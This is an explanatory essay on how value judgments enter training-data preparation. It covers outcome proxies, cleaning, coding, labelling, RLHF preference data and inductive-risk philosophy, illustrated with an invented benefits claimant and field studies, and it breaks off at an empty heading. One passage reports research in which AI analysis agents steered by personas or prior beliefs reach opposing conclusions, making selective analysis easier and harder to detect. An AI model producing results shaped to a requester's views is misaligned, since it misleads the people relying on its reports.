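# Value judgments in the preparation of training data

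## How training data is prepared and where choices enter

Training data is the set of examples developers use to build a machine-learning model, such as past loans, medical records, court files, or pairs of chatbot answers marked to show which one someone preferred. The underlying records are seldom usable as they are, so they go through data preparation before training starts. In this stage, people decide what the model should predict, which records to keep, what to do about gaps and errors, how to sort people and events into categories, and what answer to attach to each example. Some of these decisions have a right answer that anyone could look up. Others are value judgments, which the facts do not settle and which depend on what someone considers good, fair or worth the risk.

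### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning, developers give a program many cases for which they already have an answer. Ciston's *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* describes the usual layout as a table. Each row holds one case, and each column holds one attribute, such as age or income. Another column holds the label, which is the answer the model learns to reproduce. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, sometimes billions of them. Training means running the rows through the formula, comparing its output with the labels, and gradually adjusting the numbers until the two match more often. Developers can then use the formula on new cases that nobody has an answer for yet.

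Developers hold some rows back to test how well the formula works. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, describe an imaginary loan-approval system with 1,000 past cases: 600 for training, 100 for comparing versions of the model during development, and 300 for a final test. A benefits agency could use the same split for a model that flags doubtful claims. If 30 of the 300 test claims are labeled "doubtful" and the model flags 40 claims, 20 of them correctly, then the other 20 are false positives, flagged claims whose label is "not doubtful". The 10 doubtful claims it missed are false negatives. The model is right about 270 of the 300 claims, or 90%. A model that flagged no claims would also be right about 270, with 30 false negatives and no false positives, so the two models have the same accuracy even though they would affect claimants differently.

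Many models produce a score, and developers choose the cut-off above which a score counts as a flag. A lower cut-off flags more of the doubtful claims but also more of the sound ones. The two kinds of error usually harm different people. In the loan system a "positive" is a recommendation to lend, so, as Suresh and Guttag remark, lenders may worry more about false positives and applicants about false negatives. In the benefits system these concerns are reversed, because a false positive sends an investigator to an honest claimant.

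All of this counting treats the labels as correct. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, point out that a model learns to reproduce its labels whether or not they are accurate, and that the test rows usually come from the same labelling process. If the training and test labels are wrong in the same way, a good test result shows only that the model predicts the label well, and nobody can use it to find where the model is wrong about the world.

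### A benefits file in five steps

Ms Doyle, an invented claimant, gets help with her rent and works irregular hours for two employers. Her file holds an application form, twelve months of income figures, notes of phone calls and a review report. The reviewer found that the agency had paid her £640 too much after her hours went up, because she reported the change seven weeks late. The agency now wants to train a model on files like hers to pick out dishonest claims for checking.

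The team must first choose the outcome to predict. The agency's database has no column for dishonesty, which is a construct, something one wants to know about but cannot observe directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that measuring a construct means inferring it from something observable, which requires assumptions. The recorded quantity the team chooses is the outcome proxy. It might choose any overpayment above £500, which the ledger lists for every reviewed claim and which requires no judgment about motives. Or it might choose deliberate misreporting, as judged from the case notes, which is closer to what the agency means by dishonesty but slower to assess and more open to dispute. Ms Doyle's label is "yes" under the overpayment rule, but a reader who trusts the caseworker's closing remark, "seems a genuine mix-up", would enter "no" under the misreporting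 rule.

Passi and Barocas give a hiring example, in which an employer wants personable sales staff but settles for predicting sales figures because they are easier to monitor. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) considers past salary as a proxy for an employee's quality, which would build existing gender and racial pay gaps into the score. The construct is roughly the same in both examples, but the two proxies could rank different people highest. Jacobs and Wallach write out the assumption for a simpler case, income as a proxy for socioeconomic status. If *s* is status and *i* is income, the crudest version is *s* = *i*, plus a further assumption that the recorded income is the true one. The assumption is easy to dispute when written out, but they argue that practitioners tend to conflate the construct with the proxy and so never discuss the equation.

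The gap between construct and label can also differ systematically between groups, which is label bias. If the agency reviews claims in one district twice as often as elsewhere, its ledger will list more overpayments there even if the residents are no less honest. Adding more data of the same kind does not correct this bias. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two invented colleagues at a hospital. One improves a model that misses heart attacks in women by adding more women's records. The other adds more women to the data for a hiring model, but the model does not improve because the problem is in the human ratings of candidates it was trained on.

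The team next selects which cases to include. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes data collection as making choices or "implicitly accepting previously made choices". The agency's data reflects many earlier choices, because it knows about overpayments only where someone carried out a review. Some reviews were random checks and others followed tip-offs; Ms Doyle's followed an anonymous phone call. Keeping every reviewed claim gives the team a bigger table that includes her, while keeping only the random checks gives it one that more closely resembles the whole body of claimants but leaves her out. Claims that nobody reviewed have no known label, and entering them all as honest would be another choice.

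Cleaning the data involves at least three decisions about Ms Doyle. When she moved across town, a clerk opened a second record under her married name. A loose matching rule merges the two records into one row with two earlier claims. A strict rule, which guards against merging the records of different people, leaves two rows with one earlier claim each. Her income record shows £1,100 in each of ten months, a blank for March, and £5,300 in June, when an employer settled some back pay. The team can fill the blank with her usual £1,100, a step known as imputation, or enter zero on the view that no payslip means no wage. It can keep the June figure, which was real money, or treat it as an outlier and replace it with £1,100. Her average monthly income then comes out at £1,450, £1,358, £1,100 or £1,008, depending on the combination. Ciston observes that defining an outlier means deciding what is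 normal, and the £5,300 is a fair example because it is accurate but unrepresentative.

Coding sorts the remaining data into categories. Ms Doyle wrote on the form that her partner "stays three or four nights a week", but the table allows only "single" or "couple". A rule based on shared bills classifies her as single, while one based on nights under the same roof probably classifies her as part of a couple. Her jobs raise a similar problem, since she cleans offices in the morning and looks after an elderly man in the evening, but the occupation column takes only one entry.

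The last step is labelling. If the team chose overpayment as its outcome, this is mostly clerical, but the team must still decide whether to use the sum at review or after appeal. Ms Doyle's overpayment was above the £500 line at review, but the agency cut it to £410 when she appealed. If the team chose deliberate misreporting, it needs annotators, who may be people or models, to read the notes and apply a rule. One rule might count any report more than a month late as deliberate unless the file documents a reason. Ms Doyle says she rang in time, but the agency has no record of the call, so her label is "yes". Another rule might require evidence that the claimant knew of the duty and ignored it, which would make her label "no". The stricter rule treats everybody alike and leaves little to the annotator's discretion, while the more lenient one avoids labelling honest confusion as dishonesty.

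### Preference data and RLHF

No list of good answers exists for a request such as one for a bedtime story, so developers of language models show annotators two or more answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The records of these choices are called preference data. Developers use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models and that later work treats as standard. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, training fits them so that the probability of an annotator preferring A is 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%.

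Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is named for the stage in which the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much during this stage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the preference pairs. AI models also supply many of the comparisons, which cost less than a cent each, while human comparisons cost a dollar or more.

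The five steps of the benefits file also apply here. The construct is helpfulness, or more loosely whatever people want from an answer, and the outcome proxy is an annotator's pick. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first when they collected training data, but asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. If a user asks for help with something dangerous, an annotator following the training priority would favour the answer that complies, while one following the evaluation priority would favour the answer that declines, so the same pair can receive opposite labels. To select cases, they took prompts mostly from users of an OpenAI test interface, with a cap of 200 per user, and over 96% of the data was in English. A higher cap would have increased heavy users' share of the prompts the model trained on.

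*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) documents an example of cleaning in NVIDIA's dataset of over 40,000 comparisons. Three to five annotators score each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The team keeps the three scores that agree most. If even those differ by more than two points, it drops the pair, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something. Suppose five annotators enter −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2. The rule keeps the last three, whose average rounds to 2, so the second answer wins and two clear preferences for the first are discarded. Averaging all five scores would instead give zero, a tie, and the team leaves ties out of reward-model training.

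Coding depends on the rating scale. NVIDIA's scale has no zero, so an annotator who sees no difference between two valid answers has to favour one. A five-point scale with a middle option would allow a tie. Lambert notes that some early work collected preferences on an eight-point scale and then reduced them to a binary signal for training, which gives "slightly better" and "much better" the same label. Labelling depends on who the annotators are and what instructions they receive. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, while NVIDIA's vendors used more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. NVIDIA told annotators comparing computer code to check that it had enough comments. Without that instruction, an annotator might well have picked the shorter program. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligns the model to the "stated preferences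 of a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers.

### Why the choices are silent

Two careful teams could turn Ms Doyle's file into these rows:

| | Earlier claims | Average monthly income | Household | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 2 | £1,450 | Couple | Yes |
| Team B | 1 | £1,008 | Single | No |

Either row looks like a plain record of fact. Someone who receives Team B's table sees £1,008 and cannot tell that the original data included a blank month and a windfall, or that another team would have entered £1,450. The finished table contains the result of each choice but not the options the team rejected. Unless somebody recorded those options, the people who train and test the model cannot question the choices.

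Steegen and colleagues (2016) observe in *Increasing Transparency* that raw data lead to many datasets, depending on the combination of processing choices. Seven two-way decisions about the benefits files (one each for outcome, selection, coding and labelling, and three for cleaning) allow as many as 128, and the team rejects all but the one it uses. Short and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicurious* that researchers' choices in collecting and processing data are often defensible but seldom rest on a strong theoretical rationale.

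Ready-made software can settle some of these choices by default. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) presents a collection of datasets for fairness research, with software that can export the same data using different definitions of the outcome and codings of group membership. Users who don't change the settings get the defaults. AI coding tools now write preparation steps as well. In tests for *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (2026), every generated program that included sensitive attributes of people used them in ordinary training, without any technique for checking or correcting unfairness. In such a case, it may be hard to identify any person who made the choice.

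Not every choice of this kind is a value judgment. Deleting the second copy of a form that a clerk scanned twice requires no view on what is fair. Deciding that a late report amounts to dishonesty clearly does, and filling in a missing month's income falls somewhere between the two. Philosophers of science have argued, however, that values enter even choices that look technical. A choice can also alter Ms Doyle's row without changing which claims the trained model flags. Evidence is therefore needed on which preparation choices are value judgments and how much they change the trained system.

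## Philosophical arguments that preparation choices carry values

A good argument that preparing training data involves value judgments has to show that even a competent, unprejudiced person who does it properly makes them. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) sets aside several common but weaker arguments about science before offering a better one. These are that doing science at all reflects a value, that scientists choose which problems to study, and that scientists have prejudices. An opponent can answer that the first two choices come before the scientific work starts and that prejudice is a failure to do that work properly. Similarly, a benefits agency could answer that it decided to build a fraud model before anyone prepared the data, and that an annotator who dislikes claimants with foreign names is doing the job badly.

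### Inductive risk

Rudner argues that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, whoever accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would demand very high confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Statisticians make the same kind of decision when they choose a significance level. At the common 5% level, they accept a false alarm in one out of twenty tests where there is no real effect.

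The philosopher Carl Hempel later called this chance of error "inductive risk" and applied it to the final acceptance of a theory. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended it to earlier stages, including the one where researchers turn observations into data. Her main example closely resembles annotation. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats dosed with dioxin, which regulators came to rely on heavily. Pathologists have read the same slides of the female rats' livers at least three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 for the paper industry. The tumour counts changed between readings. The seven experts in 1990 had a new classification system meant to make the reading clearer, but they still had to resort to majority votes.

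A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless will produce few false positives but several false negatives. Dioxin will then look safer than it is, and regulators may allow too much of it. Calling every borderline slide cancerous risks the opposite error, at a needless cost to industry. Douglas considers hiding the dose from the pathologists. This would help if borderline slides were equally common in all groups, because the same leaning would then affect dosed and undosed rats alike. But the two higher doses left visible liver damage, and most of the borderline slides came from those doses. Annotators who read benefits files with the names removed face a similar problem if the vaguest case notes come mostly from one district office.

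Values affect how much evidence we should ask for, given what happens if the answer is wrong, but they are not evidence themselves. Douglas stresses that wanting dioxin to be safe is no reason to believe that it is.

For a single label, the argument comes down to arithmetic. Suppose a record is truly positive with probability *p*, and a correct label costs nothing. Labelling the record positive is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × cost(FP), where FP stands for a false positive. Labelling it negative has an expected cost of *p* × cost(FN), where FN stands for a false negative. The positive label is cheaper when

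(1 − *p*) × cost(FP) < *p* × cost(FN).

Adding *p* × cost(FP) to both sides gives cost(FP) < *p* × (cost(FP) + cost(FN)). Dividing by the sum of the costs gives the rule, which is to label the record positive only if

*p* > cost(FP) / (cost(FP) + cost(FN)).

Suppose that everyone who reads Ms Doyle's file puts the probability of deliberate misreporting at 0.65. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and her label is "yes". If accusing an honest claimant is four times as bad as missing a dishonest one, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 and her label is "no". (If the harm of a missed case is 1, the expected harm of "yes" is 0.35 × 4 = 1.4, against 0.65 for "no".) Readers who agree on the probability can therefore choose different labels because they disagree about how bad it is to accuse an honest person, and they can't resolve that disagreement from the case notes.

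An annotator who has never considered how bad each kind of error would be still uses some threshold. Choosing whichever answer seems more likely means using a threshold of 0.5, which treats the two kinds of error as equally bad.

The same reasoning applies to recidivism tools, which estimate whether a defendant will offend again. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (Dobbe, Dean and colleagues, 2018) points out that a false positive may be someone wrongly sent to prison, while a false negative is a dangerous person whom the tool failed to recognise. A clerk who cannot tell whether an old arrest record belongs to the defendant or to someone with the same name also needs a threshold for deciding.

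### Proxies for contested constructs

Inductive risk depends on uncertainty. If the agency could read Ms Doyle's mind, *p* would be 0 or 1 and the threshold would not matter. But two readers who knew all the facts could still disagree about her label because they disagree about what dishonesty is. Suppose they knew that she had read the letter about reporting changes and meant to ring, but put it off for weeks because she dreaded the phone queue. One could call that dishonest and the other disorganised.

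Jacobs and Wallach call a construct "essentially contested" when it has several context-dependent and sometimes conflicting meanings. Their main example is fairness. They distinguish disputes about how to measure a construct from disputes about what it means, which they regard as debates about values. Analysts who argue over whether payslips or tax returns record income better disagree about measurement, while two readers of Ms Doyle's file who differ over dishonesty disagree about what dishonesty means. Jacobs and Wallach want people to debate values openly, because a position expressed in mathematics is harder for the people it affects to contest.

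One example is EVAAS, a system that many American school districts use to estimate a teacher's effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores. Someone who thinks a good teacher keeps difficult children in school could accept every figure in the calculation and still reject the result. Jacobs and Wallach also note that the model treats each teacher as average until there is enough evidence otherwise. This measurement choice therefore includes a choice about inductive risk, because the default protects a weak teacher with little data from a bad score but denies an excellent teacher with little data a good one.

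Rearrest as a proxy for reoffending and an annotator's pick as a proxy for helpfulness raise the same difficulty. A team might object that it takes no side, because it never claimed that overpayment was dishonesty and used overpayment only because it needed a label and the ledger recorded that one. This is a fair reply for a research paper that calls its outcome "overpayment" throughout, but a poor one if the agency then sends fraud investigators to claimants with high scores. The agency is then treating overpayment as grounds for suspecting people of fraud, whatever the team believes.

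### Category schemes

*Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999) examines classification systems and their consequences, using cases as different as the racial categories of apartheid South Africa, a seventeenth-century mortality table that lists "frighted" and "itch" as causes of death, and the sorting of laundry. Bowker and Star write that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They consider this inescapable and call it "not bad, but dangerous".

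If a clerk enters "cleaner" as Ms Doyle's only occupation, her evening care work disappears from the data. If the trained model then flags carers too often, perhaps because families pay them irregularly, comparing error rates across occupations would not reveal this for people like her, because the table lists them under other occupations. Someone may eventually notice a wrong label, but an auditor cannot count cases in a category that was never recorded. This problem is separate from inductive risk and from the meaning of a proxy.

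Rating scales can hide differences in a similar way. Dobbe and colleagues give the example of Netflix, which replaced one-to-five-star ratings with "likes". The change makes rating easier, but it also alters how the system represents viewers and what it recommends to them.

Bowker and Star's claim that every category silences some point of view, and is therefore an ethical choice, is too broad if taken literally. Separating machine-washable clothes from the rest is also a classification, but it is hard to say whose point of view it silences or why anyone should mind. The claim also doesn't help an auditor with two hundred columns to check decide where to start. To be useful, the argument needs a way to identify the categories where a different choice would have changed how people were treated.

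### Reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to others

The opposing tradition defends the value-free ideal, which holds that moral and political values should play no part in justifying scientific findings. Brown, a philosopher who writes on values in science, notes that most specialists now reject this ideal. Stamenkovic (2024) describes a clear shift in recent decades towards giving outside values more influence. The arguments for the ideal are better than its low support among specialists suggests.

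Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, grants that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgment, and concludes that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests give some probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. That probability may be high enough to justify inoculating a pet monkey but too low to justify inoculating a child. The hypothesis is the same in both cases, so no single decision to accept or reject it can suit both the vet and the doctor. Applying the stricter standard to both would be wrong for the monkey. Jeffrey proposes that the scientist instead give both of them the probability and let each decide.

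In machine learning this means using soft labels, where a training example carries a probability instead of a yes or a no. If 0.65 is the right probability for Ms Doyle's file, about 65 of a hundred claimants with files just like hers misreported deliberately. A team with a threshold of 0.5 labels all hundred "yes", and the model learns that such people are almost certainly dishonest. If the threshold is 0.8, all hundred are labelled "no" and the model learns the opposite. Both models are badly wrong, and moving the cut-off on their scores afterwards cannot recover the 65%, which soft labels preserve. With soft labels, the agency could use one model to send a reminder letter to anyone above 0.5 and to open a fraud investigation only above 0.95. Jeffrey is largely right about ambiguous records, and a team that discards known probabilities ought to have a reason.

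It is hard to know where to get the 0.65. Jeffrey admits that his view presupposes a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probability, and that using such a theory would be hard even if we had one. A common shortcut is to use the share of annotators who answered "yes". Suppose 13 out of 20 annotators call Ms Doyle's late report deliberate. If the annotators are split because they weigh the evidence differently, 0.65 may be a rough estimate of a probability. If they all agree about what she did and the 13 have a broader idea of "deliberate", 0.65 is the share who understand the word that way. Somebody also has to choose what a soft label is the probability of.

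Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He argued that saying the probability is 0.65 means accepting the hypothesis that it is 0.65, and that accepting any hypothesis requires a value judgment. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Part of her case is the difference between private and public decisions. An annotator may privately feel that Ms Doyle is "probably" guilty, but must enter a number in the column. Entering 0.62 instead of 0.65 will rarely affect anyone unless the agency's cut-off lies between the two.

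### Hedging every uncertain claim

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) gives a political reason for keeping values out of research findings. It argues that in a democracy, legitimate institutions should set collective goals, and that experts who build their own values into their findings take over part of that role. The worry applies with some force to data teams, whose members are unelected but decide, for example, what counts as a couple.

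Betz agrees that someone who must assert a plain hypothesis under uncertainty has to make choices that the evidence does not determine, but he denies that scientists must assert one. They can weaken the claim until it is practically certain, for instance by reporting a range, by repeating the analysis with other models and significance levels, or by stating which result follows if one accepts a given error rate. They don't need probabilities for this. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance for its authors distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and suggests a kind of statement for each. Douglas objected in a later book that judging an estimate of uncertainty to be accurate enough is another value judgment. Betz answers that a sufficiently hedged claim is as secure as "coal burns", which decision makers rightly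 take for granted.

For data preparation, the equivalent is to keep every defensible version of the table and report how the results vary. This is good advice, but an agency that uses a model to select claims must eventually decide whether to flag the claimant. If it trained a model on each of the 128 possible tables and reported that 70 of the models flagged her, someone would still have to decide how many were enough. Betz would accept that if this person had the authority to decide and saw the whole result. If the caseworker sees only a single score, the data team has made the decision.

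Hedging also makes a statement less useful. Saying that Ms Doyle may or may not have been dishonest cannot be wrong, but it tells the reader nothing. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, maintain that inquiry involves unavoidable trade-offs that no formal method can resolve, and the choice of how far to hedge seems to be one.

Betz concedes that scientists may lack the resources to identify every uncertainty, and treats value-freedom as an ideal to approach. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, discusses a similar version, on which scientists should avoid significant value judgments "as much as possible". The argument from inductive risk does little damage to such a modest ideal. But Betz also says that his paper does not address a separate criticism, that description and evaluation are inseparable in what philosophers call thick concepts. "Dishonest" is a good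 example, because calling Ms Doyle dishonest both describes what she did and condemns it. Neither hedging nor soft labels can settle which meaning the agency should use, so neither reply defeats the measurement argument.

### Better data as the cure

Many engineers would find these arguments overcomplicated. In their view, the problem with training data is error, which better data would fix.

They are often right. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height but men do so more often and by more. A model trained on those figures would have clear label bias, which measuring people's actual height would correct. Jacobs and Wallach also cite a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, a British benefit. The system totalled each claimant's pay over a rolling one-month period, so a person who received one month's wage of £1,000 on 30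 March and the next on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose support. The monthly wage is £1,000 by any definition, so a public debate about the values behind the £2,000 figure would serve no purpose.

Better data works in these cases because there is a true value for the measurements to approach. If a ruler is unbiased, the average of many readings gets closer to a person's height as readings are added, but someone still has to decide whether to include shoes, or whether to use sitting height for a person in a wheelchair. Similarly, cleaner ledgers and better-trained reviewers would give the agency a more accurate count of overpayments, but it would still have to decide whether to look for overpayments or for lies.

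Some engineers say instead that they only build the tool and others decide how to use it. Green (2018), in *Data Science as Political Action*, quotes a computer scientist defending work on facial recognition: "Anything can be used for good. Anything can be used for bad." Green replies that trying to stay out of politics is itself a conservative political stance, because it maintains the status quo. This is too broad as a general claim, since a team that stores dates with the day first is not taking a conservative stance. The reply has more force against the builders of a fraud model. A well-meaning caseworker cannot use the tool "for good" by undoing the couple rule, because the team applied that rule before the model existed.

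### A test for mistakes, conventions and value judgments

The engineers' examples and the philosophers' examples call for different treatment, so it helps to have a question that separates them. Could two people who agree on all the facts still reasonably choose differently, with different effects on those affected? If the agreed facts settle the choice, anyone who chose otherwise made a mistake. If the facts leave it open but nobody fares any differently, the choice is a harmless convention. If the facts leave it open and people do fare differently, it is a value judgment. Applied to benefits data, the test gives results like these:

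| Choice | Do the agreed facts settle it? | Could claimants fare differently? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting two months' pay as one month's wage | Yes | Yes | Mistake |
| Recording income in pounds or in pence | No | Presumably not | Convention |
| Labelling a record at 0.65 "yes" or "no" | No | Yes | Value judgment |
| Predicting overpayment or deliberate misreporting | No | Yes | Value judgment |
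| Coding a partner who stays three nights a week as "couple" or "single" | No | Yes | Value judgment |

"All the facts" has to mean the facts that the team can obtain, including any agreed probabilities. If the test assumed perfect knowledge, it would miss inductive risk altogether, because Ms Doyle's missing income for March would be known and there would be nothing to judge. With only the obtainable facts, two people can agree that she probably earned about £1,100 and still differ over whether to enter it, because one of them minds wrongly flagging a claimant more than the other does.

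The word "reasonably" rules out the annotator who enters "yes" because he wants Ms Doyle to be guilty. It is also the vaguest word in the test, so people who dislike a rival's choice will be tempted to call that choice unreasonable and classify it as a mistake.

The test applies to the choice, whatever the motives of the person who made it. Betz imagines a scientist who settles an open question by rolling a die, and remarks that it is far from clear which values she has adopted by doing so. The same is largely true of a software default that nobody thought about. Auditors can therefore establish that a coding rule was a value judgment without being able to infer what its author valued. To learn that, they would have to ask the author or find a record. The claimant whom the agency investigates because of the die roll still has grounds for complaint, since another reasonable choice would have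 spared her the investigation.

Whether two options have different effects is an empirical question, and Douglas accepts that the consequences of an error are sometimes hard to foresee. Some kinds of model are sensitive to the scale of their inputs, so even the choice between pounds and pence may not be just a convention. To find out, someone would have to train the model both ways and compare the claims it flags.

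## Field studies of how choices are made and go unrecorded

Some researchers have studied why teams prepare data as they do by working alongside them, interviewing them and reading their instructions. Others have searched published papers for records of the same decisions. The researchers found that people made consequential choices for ordinary reasons, such as a missing column or the price of better data, and seldom recorded those choices.

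### From a good lead to a credit score above 500

Passi and Barocas draw on the six months one of them spent in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sells car dealers the details of people with poor credit who want a car loan. The trade calls these people leads. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

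Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance. Dealers approve loans by different rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to lend. But dealers had little incentive to tell CarCorp whom they had approved, and few did. The data scientists said they could not do the matching without that information.

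The team turned to credit scores, which weigh heavily in dealers' decisions. CarCorp could not legally obtain exact scores without each person's consent. It had approximate ranges for about 10% of its leads and hoped to predict the rest. The ranges came from different suppliers and overlapped; one supplier used 476–525, for example, and another 451–500. Business analysts then suggested simplifying the ranges to two classes, above 500 and below, because market research and word of mouth in the trade indicated that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of approval. The team now defined a good lead as a person with a score above 500.

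This still left the people in the 476–525 range, who could belong to either class, and the model classified them little better than chance. The team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian, but could not tell whether it would help without paying for it first. Two months later the company halted the project.

If one dealer would have accepted a man with a credit score of 480, the matching plan would have sent that dealer his details, but under the 500 rule possibly no dealer would have seen them. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was fairer, because it would have learned from the dealers' past decisions, including any prejudice in them. The 500 rule might have referred people to dealers who usually turned them away. Someone could prefer matching mainly to give every applicant a chance, or the rule mainly to stop old biases from continuing. Choosing between them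 was therefore a value judgment, but nobody on the team explicitly debated it. When a business analyst later explained the failure, he said that people have a thousand different reasons for bad credit, which makes them hard to tell apart. He was explaining why the team could not predict credit scores, and no longer considered what made a good lead.

### Choosing data under public scrutiny

Ratner and Thylstrup (2024), in *Citizens' data afterlives*, followed a Danish team from 2021 to 2023 as it developed a model to help social workers judge which children were at risk of maltreatment. This team had to justify itself more because an earlier Danish model of this kind had caused a public controversy over discrimination and surveillance. It trained its model on 173,044 referrals (reports of concern to the authorities) about 90,644 children.

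The national registers have no entry for maltreatment. The team compared several recorded outcomes and chose placement outside the home within a year of the referral. The senior data scientist said this outcome had the best predictive capabilities, and it also correlated with other signs of harm, such as psychiatric illness and school absence.

Danish law limited the choice of input data. Municipalities may not merge records across departments, so social workers could never have used a model that needed health or school files. Some team members were still curious about a "kitchen sink approach" that used everything. As a compromise, the team trained the model without those files but used some of them afterwards to check whether children with high scores also had more fractures or damaged teeth. The team wrote that fractures probably depended less on the biases of child-protection services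 than many other outcomes did. The model still learned from placements, which those services decide.

Other choices involved less discussion. The junior data scientist included the parents' age at the child's birth because it seemed an obvious risk factor, and told the interviewer, "I don't know if I discussed it with so many people."

The team also missed a problem that a bachelor's student, Therese Moreau, found by testing the algorithm. For a report of sexual abuse, it gave a two-year-old a risk score of 7, a ten-year-old 9 and a twelve-year-old 10. The authorities tend to place older children in care more often, so the outcome proxy made younger ones look safer, which is a form of label bias. The team responded by ranking children only against others of the same age, so that the highest-risk tenth contains 10% of the newborns, 10% of the one-year-olds and so on. This assumes that an equal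 share of each age group belongs in the highest-risk tenth, which is another choice that no one can settle from the registers.

Fieldwork is good at uncovering reasons like these. CarCorp's table could not have shown anyone that the cutoff of 500 came partly from trade gossip. But fieldwork cannot show how common such reasons are. Researchers can study only the organisations that let them in, and Passi and Barocas picked this project because the work of defining the problem was especially visible in it, although they saw similar dynamics in others. Fieldwork also cannot measure the size of an effect. CarCorp abandoned its model and the Danish team gave up testing on real cases, so nobody knows how many borrowers or children either set of choices would have affected. Reviews of published papers provide some of the missing counts and, together with the fieldwork, make it possible to trace how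 a choice drops out of the record.

### Inherited defaults

Choices often start to go unrecorded when a team adopts someone else's decision without treating it as a decision. CarCorp's analysts did this with the 500 line. The Danish team took its referrals from a government archive set up so that municipalities could compare how they handled reports of abuse, and the archive's designers had already decided what to record about each child.

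AI agents now bring their own defaults to data preparation. The 2026 survey *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* describes agents that look for quality problems in a table, plan the cleaning and carry it out with minimal human intervention. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) points out that such agents must often infer which steps are appropriate, and the result of one step can change what they do next.

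Most of the evidence about AI agents' habits comes from experiments in data analysis, where agents face some of the same decisions about what to measure and whom to include that they would face when preparing training data. For *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), researchers gave 150 agents the same New York Stock Exchange data. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found it rising by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found it falling by 4.6%. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running on Anthropic's Sonnet model chose one family of measures, and every agent running on its Opus model chose another. A team that chooses a model for its price may therefore also be affecting how its agents define what they measure.

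Some options may never come up. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compared human research teams with two coding agents. It lists 32 decisions that appear in the human teams' statistical models and in none of the agents', six of them about which Eastern European countries to include.

The person giving the instructions can also steer the result. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), the persona that researchers assigned to an agent changed the share of runs supporting the hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that agents with opposing prior beliefs reached opposing conclusions, and warns that agents make selective analysis easier to perform and harder to detect. An agent's code records what it did, which is more than many human teams leave behind, but it doesn't show how many other versions somebody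 ran and discarded.

### Convenience

Teams also simplify data to suit their methods. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 280 uses of datasets in 142 papers on fairness in machine learning. One of the most popular datasets covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the recidivism tool COMPAS had scored, and sorts them into six racial categories. Of the 59 papers whose handling of race could be reconstructed, 38 discarded some groups, 20 merged groups, and one left the categories unchanged. In 53 papers, only two groups remained. Only the paper that left the categories unchanged kept Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups.

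These researchers were studying fairness, so they had more reason than most to notice whom they were leaving out. They also had a good reason to simplify, because error rates for a handful of people are unstable. Simson and colleagues accept that there is no easy way around this, and suggest reporting the small groups with a measure of uncertainty. They mainly object that few papers describe the choice and even fewer defend it. They suspect that many fairness methods are more practical with two groups. A researcher who drops four categories to make a method run may not think the choice needs defending.

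Their count covers only academic papers published up to 2021, so it does not show how often companies do the same. A check of papers from 2023 found that habits were largely unchanged.

### Division of labour

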